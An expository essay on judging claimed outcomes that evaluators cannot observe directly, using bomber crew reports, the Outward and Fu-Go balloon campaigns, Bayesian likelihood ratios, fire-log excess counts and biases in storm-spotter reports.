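# Verifying self-reported outcomes when the evaluator cannot observe the target

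## The problem: a claim, a target out of sight, and the traces it leaves

A self-report is a statement about an outcome by the party that claims to have produced it. It is easy to check when the evaluator can observe the outcome, but often the evaluator cannot. Wartime air forces had to decide how far to believe their crews about damage behind enemy lines. Auditors give opinions on accounts that list money in banks they do not run. AI developers publish test results for models that outsiders cannot always examine. Historians face the same difficulty long after an event, when the place has changed or gone. In each case, evaluators work from records and physical effects that are more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false.

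Suppose a bomber crew flies at night to destroy a fuel depot beside a railway station in enemy territory. On landing, the crew reports that its bombs hit the depot and burnt it out. The crew is the claimant. The depot is the target, meaning the place, object or system in which the claimed outcome would have occurred. The evaluator is an intelligence officer at the airfield who must decide whether to send another aircraft. She cannot see the depot, but a fire there would leave traces, which are records or physical effects that she can examine. These might include a blackened roof in a photograph from the next morning, a fall in fuel traffic on the line, or an entry in the log of the town's fire brigade, if a copy ever reaches her. The fireman who wrote the log had never heard of the crew's claim, so the log is an independent record, meaning a trace made by someone who neither made the claim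 nor copied from the claimant. The squadron's typed summary of the raid is not independent, because the typist took it from the crew.

### Three questions inside one claim

"We burnt out the depot" combines three assertions, about the event (whether a fire broke out at the depot), the cause (whether this crew's bombs started it) and the size (how much burned). Any of them can be false while another is true.

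The brigade's log may establish beyond reasonable doubt that there was a fire but not what caused it, because fuel depots beside steam railways also catch fire from sparks. How much that matters depends on the background rate, which is how often the same kind of event happens without the claimed cause. If the depot has a fire once in ten years, a fire on the night of the raid is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the claim concerned grass fires across a district in a dry August, every one of them might be a coincidence. Attribution, the judgement that a particular cause produced a recorded event, therefore needs evidence about what would have happened anyway. Judging the size of the result takes different evidence. The crew may have hit the depot and started a fire that burned one shed out of ten, in which case it is right about the event and the cause but badly wrong about the result.

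Which question matters most depends on the decision. A commander awarding a medal cares about the cause, while an officer deciding on a second raid cares mainly about how much fuel is left. A photograph of burning sheds would show that there was a fire, but a hurried evaluator may treat it as answering the other questions too.

### Honest and dishonest error

In *Of Miracles*, his 1748 essay on when to believe witnesses, David Hume considers how to respond when someone tells him that a dead man was restored to life. He asks whether it is more probable that the speaker would "deceive or be deceived" than that the event happened. He thus allows that a false report may come from someone who is honestly mistaken.

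Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, was walking by the sea in thick fog when he saw what he took to be a man on horseback about half a mile away. His companion assured him that it was a seagull, and on a second look Reid saw a gull at about seventy yards. Reid later reasoned that fog, like distance, fades colours and blurs outlines, so he had assumed the object was half a mile away, and anything that looked that big from there had to be about the size of a horse and rider. He made the error as quickly as he would ordinarily see something, and he could not decide whether to call it a judgment or a perception. An aircraft crew that glimpses a glow through smoke from several thousand feet is in a similar position, and nobody on board has a much better view.

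A sincere observer may also lack the skill to identify what they saw. Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, remarks that we would accept a reported sighting of a living ivory-billed woodpecker, a bird that many believe extinct, only from an expert ornithologist, and perhaps not even then. Hope can also mislead a sincere observer. Hume's religious enthusiast may "imagine he sees what has no reality", and people who have risked their lives to burn a depot want very much to see it burn. Even when every report is correct, the total can be wrong. If three crews each truthfully report the same fire, a clerk who adds up the reports will count three fires.

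People do not always lie from bad motives. Hume describes a believer who knows his story is false and persists in it "with the best intentions in the world", for the sake of the cause. He attributes other people's lies to vanity or self-interest. Whether a false report is honest or deliberate matters mostly for the remedy. The threat of punishment may deter a liar, but it would not have helped Reid in the fog. A clearer view would have helped Reid, but it restrains a liar only if someone else can see the target too.

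An interest in the outcome does not always lead claimants to inflate their reports. A crew that hopes for a decoration gains by reporting the depot destroyed, but a factory owner who pays a charge on smoke gains by reporting little of it, and an AI developer may want high scores on a test of programming skill and low ones on a test of dangerous abilities. The evaluator therefore has to consider which answer the claimant would have preferred before deciding in which direction to discount the report. Reid writes in *Of Reasoning* (1785) that we consider what motives a witness might have to falsify. If there appears to be no such motive, and still more if the witness had reason to say the opposite, the testimony has weight whatever the witness's moral character.

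### How far a report should move the evaluator

With a few numbers, the officer can work out how much the crew's statement is worth. The measure is the likelihood ratio: how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Writing H for the claim, E for the evidence and P(E | H) for the probability of E given H:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

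Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, takes a simple form when one works in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% is 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, part of a text on forensic statistics, gives the rule in this form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

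"Prior" and "posterior" mean before and after taking the evidence into account. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose that 20% of crews sent against such depots hit them. 95% of the crews that hit report a hit, and so do 60% of the crews that miss, some because they mistook another fire for the depot and some because they don't want to admit failure. For 1,000 crews, the results are as follows.

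| | Report a hit | Report no hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs hit | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Bombs missed | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

The likelihood ratio of a reported hit is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 1.58 gives about 0.40, which corresponds to a probability of about 28%. The table gives the same result, since 190 of the 670 reported hits are real. A confident first-hand account therefore justifies raising the officer's estimate by only eight points, from 20% to 28%. On Hume's question, a reported hit is more likely to be false than true, since 480 crews deceive or are deceived and 190 report a hit that happened.

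The probability that a reported hit is real depends mainly on how often crews that miss report a hit. Even if every crew that hit reported it, rather than 95% of them, that probability would be only 29%. Cutting the rate of false reports among crews that miss from 60% to 10% raises it to 70%, and the rate would have to fall to 1.25% for the report alone to make the officer 95% sure of a hit. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the same prior odds of 1 to 4 for a medical test that is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. The ratio of those rates is 3, and a positive result raises the probability that a patient is sick from 20% to 43%.

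Suppose instead that crews report a hit 95% of the time whether they hit or miss. Then 760 of the 800 crews that missed report a hit, and 190 of the 950 reported hits are real. That is 20%, the same as the officer's estimate before the crew landed, because the likelihood ratio is 1. A report that the claimant is equally likely to make either way is not evidence for or against the claim, however sincere or emphatic it may be.

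An admission of failure is more reliable than a claim of success. In the original table, only 10 of the 330 crews that report no hit had actually made one. The likelihood ratio of such a report is 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which lowers the probability of a hit from 20% to 3%. These figures illustrate Reid's rule about motives, since crews that miss often claim a hit but crews that hit seldom deny it.

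The same formula applies to traces. If a photograph from the next morning shows a burnt roof after 60% of hits and after 3% of misses, when some other fire did the damage, its ratio is 20. The photograph alone would raise the officer's estimate of the probability of a hit from 20% to 83%. Adding the crew's report raises it to 89%, so the photograph accounts for nearly all of the increase. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if neither piece of evidence influenced the other. If the analyst who examined the photograph had read the crew's report first and saw a burnt roof because he expected one, the true combined ratio is smaller. The ratio also depends on which question the officer is asking. A burnt roof is very strong evidence of a fire, weaker evidence that this crew started it, and poor evidence of how much fuel burned.

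A high ratio can still leave a claim improbable. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye features occur in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it, so the ratio is 10, but the odds that a person with the features has the condition are only about 1 to 1,500. A claim to have done something that almost nobody manages needs correspondingly strong evidence.

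In practice, the officer can estimate the figures of 20%, 95% and 60% only from earlier raids for which both the crews' reports and some record of the actual damage survive. Without such a record, she is guessing at the rate of false reports, on which the answer mostly depends.

### Whether to trust a speaker by default

Philosophers have long disputed whether a hearer needs evidence of this kind before believing anyone. Burnyeat, in *How do I know?*, recalls the jury in Plato's *Theaetetus*, which judges a crime its members did not see. Plato held that even if the verdict is right, the jurors do not know who did it, because only an eyewitness could know. But according to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers on both sides of the modern dispute accept that we can learn from what others tell us, and they argue about how and when.

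Reductionism about testimony goes back to Hume, who held that our confidence in witnesses comes only from observing that people mostly tell the truth and that the facts usually turn out as reported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the modern requirement. A hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and she has no undefeated reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true. The view is called reductionism because it reduces this justification to perception, memory and inference. Reductionists argue that a weaker requirement would license gullibility, since it would entitle a reader to believe an anonymous blogger merely because she had no reason to doubt him.

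The opposing view is that a hearer may presume a speaker is telling the truth unless there is evidence to the contrary. Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later edition of his *Inquiry into the Human Mind*, traces this presumption to two matching instincts, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others tell us. He argues that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow with age, but we observe the reverse. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady added in 1992 that the reductionist's evidence is hard to gather without circularity, since I rely on Bill to check what Alice said, and on Carly to check Bill. Some reductionists answer that a hearer needs reasons to trust only this speaker on this occasion. The encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who has announced new pets before, and whose house one could visit to see them. That answer is little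 help to an evaluator who has never been able to observe any of the claimant's targets.

Reductionists and those who side with Reid give much the same advice about a claimant with a known interest in the outcome. A reductionist needs reasons to trust this speaker on this subject. People's general honesty is a poor guide here, because it has been observed mostly where they had nothing to gain by lying. Hume lists a witness's interest in what they affirm among the grounds for suspicion. Reid's presumption of truth rests on the premise that nobody lies without some temptation, and an interest in the outcome is a temptation. He counts the disinterestedness of witnesses among the things that can make testimony irresistible. Asking about a claimant's motives is also fair. Caraway (1994), reviewing Coady's book, notes that logicians do not count an attack on character or credentials as a fallacy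 when the matter at issue is testimony rather than argument.

A claimant's interest in being believed is a reason to trust the claim less, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, and other pressures can offset it. Hume thought full assurance required, among other things, witnesses with a reputation to lose and events so public that any falsehood would be discovered. He contrasts this with the false prophet Alexander, who began in remote Paphlagonia, so that people far away had "no opportunity of receiving better information". A claimant has the same advantage when nobody can visit the target, as long as no trace of the outcome reaches the evaluator by another route.

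## Fire logs: separating a claimed effect from events that happen anyway

On 20 March 1942 the Royal Navy began Operation Outward, releasing hydrogen balloons from a golf course near Felixstowe, England, to drift over Germany and occupied Europe. By the time the campaign ended in September 1944, it had released 99,142 balloons on the usual count. About half trailed a steel wire meant to short-circuit high-voltage power lines, and most of the others dropped incendiaries on forest, heath and farmland. The balloons carried no crew, so the Navy had no crew reports of hits, even unreliable ones. It knew how many balloons it had released and which way the wind was blowing. For everything else it depended on other people's records, which included many fires and power cuts that would have happened without the balloons.

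### What the Navy could find out

According to *Results of Operation "Outward"*, a wartime appendix, too little evidence of damage had arrived for any precise statement, and conclusive reports were unlikely ever to come. The appendix gives three reasons. First, nobody could observe the results as a bomber crew could. Germany later had the same problem with its V-1 flying bombs and tried to solve it through agents' reports. Second, photography didn't help because nobody knew which area to photograph. Third, the effect usually appeared far from its cause, so an investigator would often blame something other than the balloon's wire.

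The third reason is the way power networks fail. When a balloon's wire touches two conductors, it starts an electric arc, a circuit breaker opens some distance away, and a town loses power while the balloon drifts on. An arc can also weaken a conductor without cutting it. If the line then breaks under ice months later, the engineer who repairs it will probably blame the ice.

All this explains why a successful campaign might leave little evidence, but a failed one would leave little too, so the likelihood ratio of the missing reports is close to 1. The Navy had good reason not to conclude that Outward had failed, but it still had no reason to think the campaign had worked.

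The first useful evidence came from radio traffic of the Luftwaffe, the German air force. British listeners intercepted messages showing that fighters were trying to shoot the balloons down. German pilots had no reason to help the Navy's case, so this was good evidence that balloons were arriving and that Germany was using fuel and flying hours on them, but it was not evidence of damage on the ground. The British still felt that it justified the operation, because destroying a balloon cost Germany more than the 35 shillings Britain had paid for it. The Navy had set out mainly to burn forests and cut power, but it could measure neither and took credit for a different effect that it could detect. The cost argument may still be right, but it depends on how often fighters took off specifically to attack balloons. According to Ghost Grey's *Operation Outward*, an article on a hobbyists' aviation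 site, the Luftwaffe could not have kept up such flights, and its pilots probably met most of the balloons while flying other missions.

Reports of actual damage came mostly from newspapers in Denmark, France and other occupied countries. The journalists had not copied from the Navy, but they worked under German authorities who wanted the attacks to look bad, so the papers were probably more likely to report a burnt Danish farm than a blacked-out arms factory. Readers in London also struggled to tell fires started by balloons from those caused by accidents, sabotage or incendiaries dropped by aircraft. They judged that Outward had definitely caused some of the fires, but they could not tell how many.

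Germany's representatives made no comment. Thomas (2025) recounts in *Barrage Balloons and Power Lines* that Sweden and Switzerland, which also lay in the balloons' path, complained bitterly through diplomatic channels about damage to their overhead lines. Both governments wanted the balloons to stop, so they had a motive to exaggerate the damage, but little motive to invent it. Their protests are good evidence that the wires could damage power lines, but poor evidence about damage in Germany, because balloons that reached either country had missed their target.

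Even a cable found across a power line need not have come from Outward. Britain also flew barrage balloons, tethered by steel cables to obstruct low-flying aircraft, and these sometimes broke loose. In September 1940, eighteen months before the first Outward launch, a gale carried many of them across the North Sea. A contemporary press report held by the National Library of New Zealand describes dozens over southern and western Sweden, where they halted the trams in Gothenburg and blacked out several communities, and about 40 over Denmark, where the whole of south Jutland lost its connection. The accident helped persuade Churchill to order a study of balloons as weapons. It also means the background rate of balloon damage was above zero before the campaign began. A gale strong enough to tear barrage balloons loose can also bring down power lines by itself.

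The best evidence came after the war, when the British could read German records, which showed frequent interruptions to the electricity supply and significant damage to the network. The people who kept these records were running a power system and did not know that anyone would use their entries to judge a British operation. But engineers still had some reason to blame enemy balloons for faults, because doing so saved them from having to explain poor maintenance.

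Even in good records of this kind, the total may include faults that the balloons did not cause. Suppose a log lists 500 major faults in ten months. If engineers traced every fault to a balloon, the balloons caused all 500. If the log counts faults from all causes, the number caused by balloons depends on the network's usual fault rate. At a usual rate of 40 a month, 400 faults would have happened anyway, and the balloons account for the other 100. At 10 a month, the balloons account for 400.

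### Testing the figure of £1.5 million

A 1946 British report estimated the damage at £1,500,000 from the records then available, but concluded, with good reason, that the real amount must have been far higher. There were no records from the Russian zone of occupied Germany, and those from elsewhere became less reliable after 1943. The Germans had also tried to log interruptions on lower-voltage lines but gave up because there were so many.

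The clerk's inability to keep up with the faults is weaker evidence of frequent balloon damage than it seems, because an overloaded wartime network could also produce more faults than he could record. Missing pages can only lower the total, but mistaken attribution can raise or lower it, since clerks recorded some balloon damage as ice or sabotage and may have recorded some ordinary faults as balloon damage. The estimate could therefore be too high for the places and years it covers, even if it is too low for the campaign as a whole.

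One incident could account for most of the estimated damage. On 12 July 1942 a balloon's trailing wire struck a 110,000-volt line near Leipzig, a circuit breaker at the Böhlen power station failed to act in time, and the station caught fire. Ghost Grey puts the loss at £1 million, without citing a document, and the cost of the whole British programme at £220,000. If the 1946 estimate of £1.5 million includes Böhlen, that fire makes up two thirds of it, and all the other balloons together did £500,000 of damage. But Böhlen is in Saxony, which became part of the Russian zone, and the estimate used no records from there, so it may well leave the fire out. In that case the total should be nearer £2.5 million.

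The extent of the fire is uncertain too. According to Ghost Grey, it destroyed the entire complex. Ochs (2023), in *Kraftwerk Böhlen, Sächs. Werke, Lippendorf*, a history of the site for the heritage authorities of Saxony, mentions no such event. The works enlarged its gas plant in 1943 and 1944, bombing in 1945 hit up to 85% of the works and stopped production, and the old power station ran until 1990. Ochs is mainly concerned with what was built and when, so he may well have left out fire damage that engineers repaired within months, but he would be less likely to leave out the loss of the whole complex, since he records the bombing. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, an American list of wartime bombing targets, includes Böhlen at 238,000 kilowatts, the largest capacity of the six plants in its area. This is only weak evidence that the station survived, because the planners may have copied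 a pre-war figure without knowing about the fire. Most likely, there was a serious fire but the station survived it.

These doubts matter little to whether Outward did more damage than it cost. More than 85% of the £1.5 million would have to be misattributed before the damage fell below £220,000. If that total includes Böhlen and we remove it entirely, more than half of the remaining £500,000 would still have to be wrong. The doubts matter much more to someone deciding whether to repeat the operation, because a large part of the known damage may have depended on one faulty breaker, and there might not be another in the path of the next hundred thousand balloons.

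### Adding up the Navy's own table

The launch count seems more reliable than the damage estimates, since the Navy only had to count its own balloons. An Admiralty file breaks the launches down by payload. "Beer", "jelly" and "socks" were code names for incendiaries, while "lemon" and "jam" remain unexplained. The first row covers the mass launches up to February 1944, and the second covers the "trickle" of single balloons between April and September of that year. The last column and the bottom row are totals calculated from the file's entries and do not appear in the file itself.

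| | Wire | Beer | Jelly | Socks | Lemon | Jam | Stated total | Sum of payloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass launches | 54,369 | 24,075 | 5,900 | 9,291 | – | – | 96,625 | 93,635 |
| Trickle | 230 | 2,808 | 1,596 | 253 | 899 | 739 | 6,517 | 6,525 |
| Stated total | 54,599 | 26,883 | 7,496 | 9,644 | 899 | 739 | 99,142 | 100,260 |
| Sum of periods | 54,599 | 26,883 | 7,496 | 9,544 | 899 | 739 | 103,142 | 100,160 |

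Five of the six payload columns add up, but the socks column is off by 100. The figures for both periods don't match their stated totals, and the famous figure of 99,142 matches neither the sum of the two periods nor the sum of the payloads. If 96,625 is a misreading of 92,625, the two periods add up to exactly 99,142, but the payloads for the mass launches then exceed their total by 1,010, so no single correction fixes the whole table.

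Ghost Grey gives a different split, with 55,343 incendiary balloons and 45,599 with wires. Those add up to 100,942, which is 1,800 more than the total of 99,142. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 1,800 is a multiple of nine. Swapping the second and third digits of 55,343 gives 53,543, which brings the sum to exactly 99,142. The wire count of 45,599 is also the file's 54,599 with its first two digits swapped. The incendiary figure may therefore not come from a count at all. Perhaps somebody miscopied the number of wires and subtracted it from 99,142 to get the number of incendiaries, and somebody then miscopied the result.

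None of this changes the view of the campaign much. The candidate totals differ by about 4%, and the share of balloons with wires is 55% on the file's figures and 46% on Ghost Grey's. The check is worth making because it takes almost no effort and requires no outside evidence, such as a national total. It can show that a record contains an error but not which entry is wrong, and a table that adds up may still be false, since anyone who invents figures can also add them. Someone would have to look at the paper file to find out whether the errors are in the original or were introduced later. The National Archives' catalogue entry, *Operation 'Outward'*, lists the file as ADM 199/848, held at Kew and not available online.

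### Fu-Go and the silence of the American press

Japan used a similar weapon, called Fu-Go, against North America. Between November 1944 and April 1945, its army launched about 9,300 paper balloons into the fast high-altitude winds that cross the Pacific. Most carried incendiaries and either an explosive bomb or a further incendiary bomb. People in the United States, Canada and Mexico found or saw about 300 of the balloons. Unlike the figures in the Outward table, the monthly figures match their totals. The rounded launches add up to 9,300, and the US Army's incidents up to July 1945 add up to its stated total of 285. But the number of balloons found doesn't show how many arrived. The Japanese army expected about a tenth, or 930, to survive the crossing, and people were still finding remains in the forests of British Columbia in 2014 and 2019.

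The Japanese army could follow a few balloons by radio for part of the flight, but for results it relied largely on the enemy's newspapers. A weekly in Libby, Montana, reported a balloon found near Kalispell on 14 December 1944. Four days later a Chinese newspaper carried the story, and the army read it there. On 4 January 1945 the US Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to give the balloons no publicity, and nearly all of them complied. When a congressman mentioned the balloons in a column sent to 91 Nebraska newspapers, intelligence officers contacted every editor, and only two papers printed it. When United Press wrote a detailed article, censors had all five copies retrieved and destroyed before it went out. The Japanese army never learned of any balloon except the one at Kalispell.

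The request for press silence made a lack of reports weaker evidence that the balloons had failed. Suppose a free press would report a large balloon fire 90% of the time. The probability of no report is then 10% if there was such a fire and 100% if there was none. The likelihood ratio is one tenth, so a month without reports is strong evidence of failure. If editors are suppressing such stories, the probability of no report might be 98% with a fire and 100% without one. The ratio is then close to 1, and the army learns almost nothing from a month without reports.

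From mid-February 1945, Japanese propaganda broadcasts described numerous fires, a panicking public and casualties in the hundreds or thousands. The balloons had killed nobody by then. The only people they killed were a woman and five children who came across a bomb near Bly, Oregon, on 5 May, after the launches had ended. The broadcasters had no information from America to base their claims on, and would presumably have made them whatever the balloons had done.

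The army stopped launching balloons in April, when it was short of paper and hydrogen and had little evidence that they were reaching America. Its conclusion about fires was roughly correct, but the silence in the American press could not support it. The same silence hid the most damaging hit of the campaign, on 10 March, when a balloon struck transmission lines near Toppenish, Washington, and cut the power to the Hanford works, which was making plutonium for the atomic bomb. The reactors took three days to return to full capacity.

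American officials attributed no forest fires to the Fu-Go balloons, and only one or two small grass fires. This finding needs other support, because it could simply mean that nobody looked. Forest rangers had orders to report landings and recoveries, and from May 1945 the army stationed aircraft and 2,700 troops in the Pacific Northwest to fight the fires it feared. The weather is the strongest support for the finding. Most of the balloons fell on forests that were snow-covered or too damp to burn easily, and much of the American West had an exceptionally wet 1945. Wartime officials did have a motive to play down the damage, but they lifted the press blackout on 22 May to warn the public, and they had little to gain from denying a forest fire after Japan surrendered. An incendiary could have burned a few acres of remote woodland without anyone connecting it to a balloon, but it is very unlikely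 that the balloons caused large forest fires that everyone missed.

The Americans, too, had a target they could not observe: the balloons' launch sites. Geologists who examined sand from the ballast bags thought that it probably came from Shiogama, on the north-east coast of Japan, and less probably from Ichinomiya, further south. Of the two, only Ichinomiya was a launch site. Analysts then examined aerial photographs of Shiogama and thought they could see inflated balloons on the beach. They were looking there only because the geologists had pointed to it, so their reading of the photographs was not independent evidence for the geologists' answer.

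### Counting the excess

Most fires carry no sign of what started them. A log of many fires can still show whether something added to their number, even if nobody can explain a single one of them. The method is to subtract the events that would have happened anyway:

excess = observed events − expected events

The expected number of fires is the background rate multiplied by the length of the period. By chance, the count will be higher than expected in some months and lower in others, so the evaluator also needs to know how much it normally varies. If fires break out independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is the square root of the expected number.

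In a hypothetical district, fire brigades normally log 100 fires a month, with a standard deviation of √100, or 10. In the first month of a balloon campaign they log 115, which is 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone produces 115 or more fires in about one month in thirteen. An officer who counted every such month as a success would report nearly one success a year on average, even if no balloons were launched.

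Now suppose the same thing happens for nine months. The expected number is 900, the standard deviation is √900, or 30, and the excess is 135. That is 4.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 such periods. The monthly effect is no larger, but over nine months the excess has grown ninefold and the standard deviation only threefold, so the excess is three times as many standard deviations as it was after one month.

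Even when every assumption holds, the true number of extra fires could be anywhere from about 70 to 200. The log doesn't show which of the 1,035 fires were the extra ones, so any one fire has only about a 13% chance of being among them. The calculation shows that something caused extra fires, but not that it was balloons, since in 1942 it could also have been the Royal Air Force.

Extra fires are much easier to detect where few fires happen anyway. If a wet forest normally has 4 fires a month, the standard deviation is 2, and 15 extra fires in one month are 7.5 standard deviations. This is another reason to trust the finding about Fu-Go, because the damp that kept the incendiaries from starting fires also kept other fires rare, and a real effect would have been easy to notice.

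The figure of 4.5 standard deviations is correct only if the officer knows the background rate exactly. If she estimated her 100 fires a month from only nine earlier months, that estimate has its own chance error, and the figure falls to 3.2. A background rate that is wrong for the campaign year is a worse problem. If the year is dry and the district would have had 115 fires a month anyway, the weather explains the whole excess. Collecting more months of data does not help, because the total error from the wrong rate grows as fast as the excess.

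It also depends on fires being independent, which they are not. One thunderstorm can start a dozen in an afternoon, and a dry week makes every dropped match and engine spark more dangerous across the whole district at once. Real counts therefore swing more widely than the square root suggests. Suppose that the underlying rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has a second term:

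variance = expected + (0.30 × expected)²

For one month, the variance is 100 + 900 = 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 32 instead of 10, and a month with 15 extra fires is ordinary. Over nine months, the answer depends on whether good and bad months partly cancel out or the whole period shares one dry spell.

| Assumption about the background | Standard deviation over nine months | 135 extra fires, in standard deviations |
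|---|---|---|
| Known exactly, fires independent | 30 | 4.5 |
| Estimated from nine earlier months | 42 | 3.2 |
| Rate varies by 30%, each month separately | 95 | 1.4 |
| Rate varies by 30%, all nine months together | 272 | 0.5 |

The same 135 fires can therefore be overwhelming evidence or no evidence at all. To know which row applies, the evaluator needs logs from several earlier years showing how much the count varies when nobody is attacking.

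### When the wind decides the launch

An evaluator without those earlier logs might compare days with a launch to days without one. Because both kinds of day come from the same season and the same brigades, dry years distort the comparison less. But Outward launches needed a suitable wind, and wind also spreads fires and brings down power lines, so some of the damage on launch days might have happened anyway.

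Suppose the balloons have no effect on fires, and a west wind blows on 50 of 100 days. There are 5 fires on each west-wind day and 3 on each of the others. The crews launch on 40 of the west-wind days and 5 of the others. Launch days then average 4.8 fires and other days 3.4, so the balloons appear to increase fires by 42%. Comparing only west-wind days correctly shows no effect, because there are 5 fires a day whether or not the crews launch.

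Some windy days had no Outward launches because the Navy often suspended them during large air raids on Germany, for fear of damaging Allied bombers. Those days make an especially poor comparison because the bombers were also starting fires and cutting power lines. The days without balloons would look unusually bad, and the balloons might even appear to prevent fires. An analyst could keep only the districts far from the bombing, but she would still miss any line that a wire had weakened and that broke weeks later, on a day without launches. Tossing a coin on each suitable morning to decide whether to launch would have separated the effect of the launches from that of the weather, but it would have meant giving up half the launches.

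The wind determined the season of the Fu-Go launches as well as the day. The high-altitude winds over the Pacific are strongest from November to March, when the forests of the Pacific Northwest are wettest. Anyone who compared the launch months with the following summer would have found fewer fires while the balloons were falling. Comparing the launch months with the same months of earlier years would correct for the season, but not for the exceptional rain and snow of 1945.

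## Spotter reports: what observers miss and when several reports count as one

A fire enters a brigade's log only if somebody sees it and reports it. Counting the excess over a normal month works if the log catches the same share of fires every month, and it goes wrong if that share changes. Press reports of balloon damage had a similar weakness, because they covered some kinds of damage better than others. As a formula:

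recorded events = true events × detection probability + false reports

The detection probability is the chance that an event which happened enters the record.

Suppose two districts each have ten severe storms. The first is full of towns and main roads, and its detection probability is 90%. The second is mostly forest, and its detection probability is 40%. If nobody sends in a false report, the record will show an average of nine storms in the first district and four in the second. Someone who compared only these counts would wrongly conclude that the first district has more than twice as many storms.

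An evaluator who knows the detection probabilities can divide the recorded counts by them and get ten storms for each district, but the forest estimate is much less certain. Chance alone will usually put the number of recorded forest storms anywhere from two to six, which gives estimates from 5 to 15. A false report also distorts the forest estimate more. One false report in each district raises the counts to ten and five, and the estimates to 11.1 storms for the towns and 12.5 for the forest.

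To estimate the detection probability, the evaluator needs a second record of the same events. Suppose a survey team finds damage from 50 separate storms in the forest, and spotters had reported 20 of them. The spotters' detection probability is then about 20/50, or 40%. This works only if the team chose where to look without using the spotters' reports. Otherwise, it will mostly find storms the spotters had already reported, and the estimate will be far too high.

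### When the forecaster collects the reports

In the United States, local National Weather Service offices issue tornado and severe thunderstorm warnings. Each office also gathers most of the reports used to judge whether its warnings were right. A thunderstorm counts as severe if it produces a tornado, hail at least an inch across, or gusts of at least 58 miles an hour. Few storms pass over an instrument that could measure these conditions, so the offices rely on trained volunteer spotters, the police and the public.

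Suppose an office correctly warns of all ten storms in each of the invented districts. Reports will confirm nine warnings in the towns but only four in the forest, so the office will appear to have raised six false alarms in the forest when it raised none. Warning offices therefore have a good reason to phone people in a warned area and ask what they saw, and they commonly do. They have less reason to phone people in a county where they issued no warning.

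Even if every one of those calls produces a true report, the result can mislead. Suppose the office warns of 10 out of 20 severe storms, and the calls raise the detection probability from 40% to 80%, but only for storms with a warning. The record then holds eight storms with a warning and four without. The office seems to have warned of two thirds of the severe storms, but the true figure is half. (Meteorologists call this share the "probability of detection", but it measures how often the forecaster foresaw a recorded storm, not how often a storm entered the record.) Making as many calls where there was no warning would remove the bias, and so would giving the job to someone outside the office.

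The number of reports is also a poor guide to how bad a storm was. *Buyer Beware* (Trapp et al., 2006) compared official reports of wind damage with research teams' ground and aerial surveys. In one case, a handful of reports represented widespread and costly damage, while in another, many reports came from a storm that had done comparatively little.

Population explains some of this unevenness. Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Population Influences on Tornado Reports in the United States*, expected the number of people living nearby to affect reports of weak tornadoes more than reports of strong ones, because people are more likely to miss a small tornado. They found this around Atlanta, Des Moines and Champaign, Illinois, but the opposite in Oklahoma. They suggest this is because investigators rate a tornado by the damage it does, so a violent tornado that crosses empty pasture can be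 recorded as a weak one. If they are right, sparse population lowers the recorded strength of tornadoes as well as the number reported.

Estimated wind speeds err in the other direction. An observer who overestimates by a quarter will report a gust of 47 miles an hour as 59, so an ordinary storm is recorded as severe and a false alarm counts as a successful warning. *Reliability and Climatological Impacts of Convective Wind Estimations* (Edwards, Allen and Carbin, 2018) examined about 150,000 American gust reports, roughly nine in ten of them estimates. Unlike actual wind speeds, the estimates clustered on numbers ending in 0 or 5. Trained spotters were fairly accurate, but the public, storm chasers and the Weather Service's own employees tended to guess too high. The paper also found signs, mainly in the Southeast, that the need to verify warnings had influenced the reports.

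### Judging a single report

Historians have long had to judge how far to believe one person's account of events they cannot observe. Langlois and Seignobos, whose *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) became a standard manual, compare the historian to a chemist who knows his experiments only from a laboratory boy's reports. They mainly advise asking how close the writer was to the event in time and place, whether he was in a position to observe it, what he stood to gain from his version and whether he got it from someone else. They insist on asking these questions about each statement separately, because a document that is right about one thing may be wrong about another. For example, a soldier's letter may be excellent evidence of the food in his trench but worthless as evidence of the general's plans.

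Checking the earliest record often saves a lot of argument. Early in the Second World War, a speech by Hitler alarmed the British because he seemed to be threatening them with a secret weapon. R. V. Jones, the physicist who led scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, recalls in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* that the alarm came from a mistranslation. A BBC recording of the speech showed that Hitler meant the Luftwaffe as a whole.

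Many intelligence services adopted the Admiralty code, named after British naval intelligence, because they wanted a quicker way to assess reports than writing an essay on each one. The code grades the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
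| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

The separation matters because good sources make mistakes and unknown ones are sometimes right. In November 1939 the British legation in Oslo received an anonymous letter about German weapons research. Its source could only have been rated F, but much of the letter proved correct. An officer who discarded every report from an unknown source would have discarded this letter along with many worthless reports, since, as Jones recalls, casual informants appear in large numbers at times of alarm.

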